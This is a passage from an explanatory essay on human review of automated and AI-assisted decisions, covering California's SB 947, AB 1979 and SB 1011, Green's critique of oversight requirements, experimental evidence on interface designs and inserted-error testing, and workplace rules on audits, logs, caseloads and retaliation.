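Khan put California's SB 947 in her third group because the version she described required a human reviewer to compile independent evidence. Lawmakers weakened that requirement before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

According to the final text in CalMatters' record of the bill, California's SB 947 bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies *primarily* on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. This is narrower than the description in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), which reported that the new laws "ban employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone".

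The law does not define "solely" or "primarily". Suppose a delivery company's software recommends dismissing a driver for lateness. If the software sends the dismissal letter by itself, the company has clearly relied solely on it. If a manager treats the recommendation as the main reason but also checks the driver's record, the company has probably relied primarily on it. If the recommendation is a minor factor beside three customer complaints and a written warning, the duty to corroborate probably does not apply. The hard case is a manager who reads the recommendation and clicks "approve". The manager is formally a human decision-maker, but had no reason for the decision other than the software's output.

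The burden of proof narrows this loophole. In a case brought under these provisions, once someone has shown that the employer used the system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer whose manager only clicked "approve" would have little evidence that it did not rely primarily on the system.

The greater weakness is what counts as corroboration. The reviewer may use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses, but may instead use the data that produced the system's output. If the software counted 40 late deliveries, the manager can confirm the result by counting them again in the delivery log. That would catch an arithmetical error but would not reveal that the depot had loaded the van an hour late each morning. CDF Labor Law's *Robots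 Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files and other records. This is prudent, but the provision makes those sources optional.

If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision. An employer that relied primarily on the system must tell the employee in writing that it did so, that a person reviewed the decision, and whom to contact. If the employee asks, the employer must also describe the employee's data that the system used. The driver could then point out the problem at the depot, but only after losing the job.

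According to a California Legislature analysis, a stricter earlier version required an independent investigation even when a system's output had only assisted the decision. The bill also once let workers sue for damages. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirmed that the final law leaves enforcement to the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors. The earlier version would have been more likely to catch the delivery company's mistake, but it would also have required an investigation before a minor reprimand in which a software report played a small part.

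### AB 1979 and SB 1011

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, a bill on clinical decision support whose wording had changed in a similar direction. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) says the April version required a hospital or clinic to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on a tool's output and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement when approving it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), lawmakers later required only that the professional retain the ability to exercise independent judgement. They then dropped the ban on decisions based solely on the output, and required the hospital only to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional retained this ability.

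The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), therefore does not require a doctor to think independently about any particular patient. This may be less of a loss than it seems, because such a requirement would make the doctor the obvious person to blame. A rule about what the doctor is able to do concerns the hospital instead. A patient's lawyer could argue that a hospital that allows two minutes per case has not taken reasonable steps. But the law sets no time standard and no specific penalty for the hospital. Its enforcement provisions mention violations by physicians, which the state's medical boards handle, and injunctions against unlicensed practice.

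AB 1979 also contains a rule of Khan's fourth kind. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and from using AI to direct unlicensed staff to perform one.

SB 1011 would have covered AI in California's electricity and gas networks. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that it was McNerney's second attempt at such a law, after a similar bill stalled in 2025. An earlier version of SB 1011, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), required reviewers to have relevant expertise and enough information, time and data to evaluate the output. They also needed "unimpeded authority" to reject it without suffering for doing so, and had to be free of targets or workflows that made rejection impractical. Utilities would have had to show that understaffing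 did not make the review nominal.

This list addressed almost everything that went wrong at naviHealth and Cigna. On 18 May, lawmakers removed the four conditions and left the state's utilities commission to set requirements for review and decide how many staff it needed. Ten days later, McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. It was still there when the legislative session closed at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

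### How the laws define review

The table compares what these texts require of the reviewer.

| Law or bill | Enough time | Competence | Authority to reject | Evidence to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | In guidance | In guidance | In guidance |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Perhaps, as "support" | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK test | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
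| Virginia HB 1642 | No | No | No | No |
| California SB 947 | No | No | Partly | Yes, but the system's own data can be enough |
| California AB 1979 | No | Yes, a licence | Partly | No |
| California SB 1011, before 18 May (not passed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Virginia's law defines review purely by a person's presence. The UK requires more than presence but leaves regulators and courts to decide how much more. Of these texts, only the version of SB 1011 that lawmakers abandoned covers all four conditions.

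Of the conditions for a proper check, the laws most often omit enough time, although it is one of the easiest to inspect. In the busy office, finding the letter that explains a family's income takes five minutes. If each of Nina's 200 cases needed a search like that, they would take more than 16 hours, over twice her eight-hour day. An inspector could find this shortfall in the staffing records without reopening any cases. Legislators may avoid setting a minimum time per case because cases vary so much and a fixed minimum would waste time on easy ones. But a law could require the employer to measure how long a proper check takes and to staff the work accordingly.

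### Green's objection

Green thinks that better definitions would not solve the problem. In his view, research on automation bias and overrides shows that people cannot reliably do what these laws ask of them. He argues that even "meaningful" review offers weak protection, because a competent official with full authority to override an algorithm will often do so in the wrong cases.

Green's deeper worry is that a review requirement makes a bad system acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court was concerned about errors and bias in such programs, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because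 the score serves no purpose unless it changes some sentences for the better. He argues that if the court did not trust the program, it should have barred judges from using it until the program was better.

Review requirements also let an organisation praise its software while disclaiming responsibility for it. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when people raised concerns, it called the result only a "second opinion" for staff to check.

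The blame then falls on the staff who review the output. For example, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief called their work "sloppy" on national television and said that facial recognition had not failed, although he himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly. The known error rate was a strong reason to do so, but it was an even stronger reason for the chief not to use the system.

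Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves staff decisions and that any planned human review works. Adding a reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy. The agency would then have to publish its justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process.

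Nina's city could produce this evidence by giving officers several hundred old cases with known answers, allowing 144 seconds for each, and counting the errors they caught. If they caught almost none, the city would have to change the workload or give up the tool. The failure would be evidence against the plan rather than against Nina, and the city would discover it before any family had lost money.

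### Replies to Green

Green's evidence mostly concerns accuracy, but some supporters value human review for other reasons. A review on the legal site Jotwell connects human judges to the rule of law, which requires anyone who dispenses justice to be subject to the laws they apply, as software is not. This is a good reason to keep a human judge in a criminal trial, even one who makes slightly more mistakes than software would. It is a much weaker reason to have an officer approve a decision without opening the file, because the family gets neither a hearing nor a considered judgement from a fellow citizen.

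Reviewers also sometimes catch errors. Michigan's figures suggest this, and Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Whether review works depends on the task and the people, so a general claim that it fails is too strong. There is even less support for the assumption behind general laws requiring review, which is that it works.

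Khan describes review requirements as a "hard-won victory" against pressure for total automation. Without them, an employer could remove the worker, who is the last person able to object. She thinks the stronger kinds could protect workers, and notes that the bills have become more detailed and that unions are negotiating their own review rules. She shares Green's fear that businesses will reassure the public with a human who merely watches the process, but she wants to write better requirements rather than stop relying on them, as he proposes.

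The evidence partly supports each of them. A reviewer without time or authority can hardly protect anyone, so laws that guarantee both would remove the worst cases. But the physicians in the Pakistani trial had time, training and complete freedom to reject the AI's advice, and wrong recommendations still misled them. Meeting all four conditions in the table would not have prevented that.

Green's proposal is designed for governments, and a private insurer has no electorate to approve its software. Approval can also go out of date, for example if a city wins it with 20 cases per officer and raises the number to 200 a year later. The AI Act contains something like the first half of his plan. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private companies must assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee it. They must report the results to a regulator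 but do not need public approval.

A law could combine the two approaches by requiring a reviewer, guaranteeing the reviewer's time and authority, and making the employer test whether the review catches errors, both before the tool goes into use and whenever the workload changes. None of the laws in the table requires this test.

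## Designs and workplace rules that make an override possible in practice

An employer can find out, without waiting for a law, whether its staff can catch the AI's errors. If they can't, the employer can change the screen they work on, the time they have, or the way managers treat people who reject a suggestion.

In a framework published in 2026, Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. To notice a problem, a person must have the right information, spot the relevant part and interpret it correctly. To act on it, they need authority, skill, willingness and a remedy that is feasible in the time available. Changes to the screen mostly help people notice problems, while workplace rules mostly help them act.

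There is much more evidence about screen design than about workplace rules. Even the evidence on design is limited, because most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

### Judging the case before seeing the suggestion

A worker who sees the AI's answer first may never examine the case properly. The system can instead ask for the worker's answer before showing the AI's, so that any disagreement gives the worker a reason to look again.

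*Who Goes First?* (2022) describes a test with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's flags immediately, while others had to make a provisional diagnosis first. On findings radiologists usually agree about, those who made a diagnosis first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw the flags immediately. When the AI was right, those who made a diagnosis first did slightly worse, at 94% against 96%. Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups.

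The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, and those 70 were about 5% of the judgements that differed from the AI's. The kidney specialists who saw GPT-5's suggestions after answering also kept many wrong answers. Asking workers to judge first may therefore make them too attached to their own answers instead of too trusting of the AI.

Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske found a larger benefit in *Thinking Twice* (2026). They gave 130 people two puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People without AI got 33% right, people who could consult ChatGPT immediately got 49%, and people who had the chance to answer alone before consulting it got 67%. This last group also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions as the group with immediate access, which may explain much of the difference. The experiment shows that a first attempt can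 lead people to seek good advice. It didn't test whether a first attempt helps them reject bad advice, because ChatGPT's answers were always correct.

Asking workers for their own answer before showing them the AI's suggestion didn't add time in the veterinary study, where both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But a support agent who wrote a reply before seeing the draft would lose most of the time the tool saves. To limit that loss, an employer could ask for a first answer in a random tenth of cases, which would also show whether staff were losing skill. Answering first might also help a worker legally, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had looked at the scan before seeing the AI's result.

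### Prompts that force reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The three steps were clicking to see the suggestion, waiting 30 seconds for it, and answering alone before seeing it.

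| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced the harm from wrong advice, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall performance barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people's accuracy on the rest fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Forced reflection seems to have made people somewhat more sceptical of all the AI's advice.

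People also tended to dislike the designs that helped them. They rated the forced-reflection designs as more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. An employer that chose a design by staff preference could therefore pick the least effective one. The forced-reflection designs worked better for people who enjoy hard thinking.

Newer results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft, some with planted errors. They used one prompt to have people identify the plan's hidden assumptions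 and another to have them consider what would happen if a step changed.

People prompted to look for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people prompted to consider changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who saw no prompt. Using both prompts was no better. Participants thought the changes prompt was more helpful, although people who saw it accepted more flawed drafts than any other group. The evidence for the assumptions prompt is also inconsistent. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, it was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt.

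A better-organised screen may not make workers' checks more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An employer that relied on staff feedback would probably have judged the display a success.

### Showing doubt and withholding suggestions

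A worker with limited time needs to know which suggestions to check. Showing the AI's confidence can help, as it did in the later trial of physicians using ChatGPT. But in the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence when it was low worked no better than an explanation alone.

The confidence figure also has to be accurate, meaning that about 70% of the suggestions marked "70% confident" should be right. The vendor or employer has to check this on the employer's own cases. Even accurate figures can mislead people who don't know how to combine them with their own judgement, as happened to the radiologists who read chest X-rays.

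The tool could instead stay silent when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with severe breathing problems. An AI estimated how likely each of three causes was. Some clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of its wrong estimates. The table covers only decisions where the researchers classed the AI's estimate as potentially harmful.

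| | No AI | Wrong estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong estimates stopped the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing estimate to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though each had confirmed that it did not mean this. Clinicians who had used decision support before missed only slightly more needed treatments than they did without AI, so practice may help, but the researchers did not test this difference statistically.

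The method also faced an easier test in the experiment than it would in a workplace, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and could withhold every wrong estimate. A tool in a workplace has to predict which of its suggestions are wrong, and will sometimes show a bad one or hide a good one.

When an AI withholds advice on some decisions, this can also change how people treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had an AI give no advice on a random subset of personal finance decisions. People who considered themselves experts then accepted more of its remaining advice, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own views. Those who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less. The advice was always sound, so the experiment does not show whether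 self-described experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

### Giving a reason for acceptance

Requiring workers to give a reason for accepting a suggestion, as well as for refusing it, would reduce the advantage that agreeing reportedly had at naviHealth. Gaube and colleagues propose a template for documenting oversight that includes the reasons for decisions, but they did not test whether recording those reasons improves the decisions.

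If workers had to give a reason every time they accepted or refused a suggestion, and each reason took 15 seconds to write, a worker with 300 cases a day would spend 75 minutes on reasons and would soon start pasting in the same sentence. Asking for a reason in a random tenth of cases, both accepted and refused, would take under eight minutes a day. A useful question would be which piece of evidence decided the case, such as the date of the current tax rule, because another person can check the answer.

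### Inserting known errors

Employers can add errors on purpose to measure whether staff catch them. Airports have done this for years with software that projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. The screener then learns immediately whether the threat was fake. People often miss things they rarely see, and the fake threats also address this problem by giving screeners something to find.

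Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took over four years at a European airport. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. This is unusually good evidence that inserted errors can measure performance in a real job.

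A score for one person requires many tests, however. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and 30% was random error. That is enough for a rough first indication, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its reliability becomes

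kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 tests and 0.9 about 390. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores. An office that spreads 100 inserted errors across 20 workers tests each person only five times, far too few to rank them.

Errors inserted to test reviewers may also differ from real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of the test images contained visual flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, write that people may be more careful when they suspect a test, so test results probably overstate everyday performance. They also note that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld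 from them, while no AI company has published a similar test of the people who review its AI agents' work.

Reviewers should be tested separately on whether they notice missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The remaining seven were all omissions. Human reviewers may miss different things, but a test that only inserts false statements would not show whether they notice omissions.

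### What 40 out of 100 means

Suppose a company adds 100 known errors to a month's suggestions and its staff catch 40. If the catches are independent, the detection rate for errors like these is probably between 31% and 50%. That is enough to disprove a claim that staff catch nearly everything. The test doesn't measure how often the tool's own suggestions are wrong, because the company decided how many errors to add.

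In the same month, the tool makes 10,000 real suggestions, and staff override 200 of them. Experts recheck all 200 and find that 80 overrides fixed an error and 120 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If staff also catch 40% of real errors, the tool made 200 errors in total, and staff missed 120 of them.

To test that assumption, the experts recheck a random 500 of the 9,800 accepted suggestions. If the assumption were right, they would expect about six errors, but they find 16. That implies about 314 missed errors among the 9,800, so staff caught 80 of about 394 errors, or about 20%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the real detection rate is probably between 14% and 29%. Either the inserted errors were easier to catch than the real ones, or staff recognised them as tests.

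The score of 40 also leaves out the right answers that staff changed to wrong ones. They fixed 80 errors and introduced 120, so review added 40 errors overall and this office did not break even. Someone who rejected every suggestion would have caught all 100 inserted errors, so the company should also test staff on suggestions it knows to be right and count how many they reject.

The score also doesn't show why staff missed 60 errors. The company could repeat the test with twice as much time per case. If staff then caught 80, the workload would be the main problem. If they still caught 40, they would probably need better information, better training or a different tool.

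Inserted errors must never reach a customer or patient. The software could hold back any message containing one and show the agent the correct answer, though this would cause a short delay. In a hospital, using old cases outside normal work would be safer.

### Audits and workload limits

Auditing accepted suggestions as well as overrides takes expert time. If each recheck takes six minutes, 500 of them take 50 hours. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes records for auditing AI-written research work that offices could also use. For a random sample of outputs, the company would record the type of human review, how much AI assisted the review, what defects the work contained, how serious they were and when they were found. If most serious defects are found only after review, the review is ineffective.

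Employers can also use audits to set a workload limit. The employer times experienced staff as they check a random sample of cases without a quota, then divides the working day by the average time per case. This average should be the mean, not the median. If 70% of cases take one minute and 30% take eight, the median is one minute but the mean is 3.1. In 390 minutes of working time, a person can check about 126 such cases, whereas the median would give a limit of 390.

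The employer can then insert errors at this pace and at a slower one to see whether workers catch more of them at the slower pace. A limit set without such a test may be arbitrary. EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes during a session.

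With a proper limit on each reviewer's workload, the employer may need three times as many reviewers, which could cost more than the tool saves. The employer would then have to decide whether to check only some cases, let the software decide, or stop using the tool.

### A log that covers the employer too

After a harmful decision, a log could help to allocate responsibility fairly if it preserved the following information:

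| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact suggestion, the tool's version and any confidence figure | Whether the tool was wrong and whether the worker had a warning |
| The evidence available and the steps needed to open it | Whether the worker could have found the error |
| The time spent and the number of other cases open | Whether the worker had time to check |
| The action taken, any request for help and the manager's reply | Who really made the decision |
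| The caseload, targets and bonuses in force that day | What pressure the employer applied |
| Faults that staff or the vendor had already reported | Who knew about the problem, and when |

In the tax example, a log that records only the suggestion, the time and the action might show that the agent sent an outdated instruction after 20 seconds. The full log might also show that the agent had three other chats open, that the link to the current rule was broken, and that a colleague had reported the same error two weeks earlier. Most of the responsibility would then shift to the employer.

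The log can still be misleading. Someone who knows the rule may need only twenty seconds, and an open document doesn't prove that anyone read it. Managers can also use the log to rank staff by time spent, and staff who know this may leave documents open to look careful. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) warns that poor working conditions can reduce reviewers' motivation and attention, so a log that feels like surveillance to staff could weaken the review it is meant to document.

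An employer can reduce this risk by using combined figures for routine quality checks and opening a worker's records only after a complaint, a serious error or a request from the worker. The worker should see the whole entry, including the targets, and be able to add an explanation. Someone outside the worker's chain of management should hold the log, so that a manager cannot remove evidence about the caseload.

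The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping the log may be too short for a customer who discovers a tax penalty a year later, but longer storage also keeps more information about the worker. The employer could keep records of the tool and the targets for several years and delete individual timings sooner, except where there is a complaint. Deleting the timings would remove some evidence that might help a worker in a late dispute.

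### Rules on targets, time and discipline

A log may help a worker after something has gone wrong, but it does not make refusing a suggestion safer at the time. The following rules are meant to make refusal safer, although the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

**Protection from retaliation** is meant to reduce workers' fear of being disciplined for an override. An employer could get around a rule like the one in AB 2575 by citing slowness instead of the override, so a stronger version would require the employer to prove that it would have taken the same action without the override. Because careless workers might also try to use this protection, the employer should be able to discipline someone for a bad override after an expert has reviewed the case, by the same standard it applies to the bad acceptance of a suggestion.

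**A ban on agreement targets** would prevent the practice that former naviHealth staff described. The company would lose a simple number for judging individual staff and would have to pay for audits if it wanted a better measure.

**Paid checking time** means that time spent checking counts towards quotas and bonuses. A productivity score like the one reported at Cigna would then no longer fall when a doctor investigated a case. Some people might take longer than necessary, but managers could fairly ask why, based on the measured checking times. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts' estimates shifted further towards the AI's advice under time pressure. This is evidence for giving people time, but not for this particular way of paying for it.

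Union contracts can make these rules enforceable, because a worker can take a breach to an arbitrator rather than to the manager who set the target. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with Hollywood studios bars companies from requiring writers to use AI software, which goes further than a right to reject individual suggestions. It also requires companies to tell writers when material they receive is AI-generated. The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS has barred dismissals based solely on GPS data, except for dishonesty, and a similar clause could cover decision logs.

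A union contract for reviewers could also set the caseload and give the union access to combined audit results. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and an American contract would not normally cover an outsourcing firm's agents in the Philippines. Detailed clauses can become outdated when the tool changes, so the union and employer would need a way to revise them.

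When a tool keeps repeating an error, it matters that someone can withdraw it. An agent can refuse the outdated tax instruction 20 times, and the tool will still show it to everyone else. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs from those who watch for patterns and can change or suspend the system. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrides a wrong result, and a clinical leader can suspend the AI for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor.

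An employer could agree in advance to switch off the affected part of the tool after three confirmed reports of the same serious error, and to keep it off until someone fixes the error. Staff would lose some good suggestions in the meantime, so the employer should switch off only the topic involved where it can.

### Testing the whole arrangement

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing whether an organisation's oversight meets the AI Act's requirements. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that reviewers have learned about automation bias and that there is a stop button. Or the auditor can watch reviewers work with the system and measure whether they detect errors and override them correctly.

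Nina's busy housing benefit office could pass a cheap checklist if she has had training and her screen has a button for rejecting a recommendation. A practical test would show how few errors she can catch, but it needs people who can design and interpret experiments, and its result may not apply to another office. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat such tests. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running a practical test when a checklist gives an unclear result.

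Gaube and colleagues applied their own template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what showed that responsibility could fall between two people who both had the job of overseeing the system. But the exercise tested whether people could use the template, not whether it helped them catch more errors.

Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards. A company can guard against this by writing down the pass mark and the consequence of failure before the test. For example, it might require staff working at their normal pace to catch 70% of inserted errors and wrongly change no more than 1% of correct answers, and commit to reducing their caseload if they fall short.
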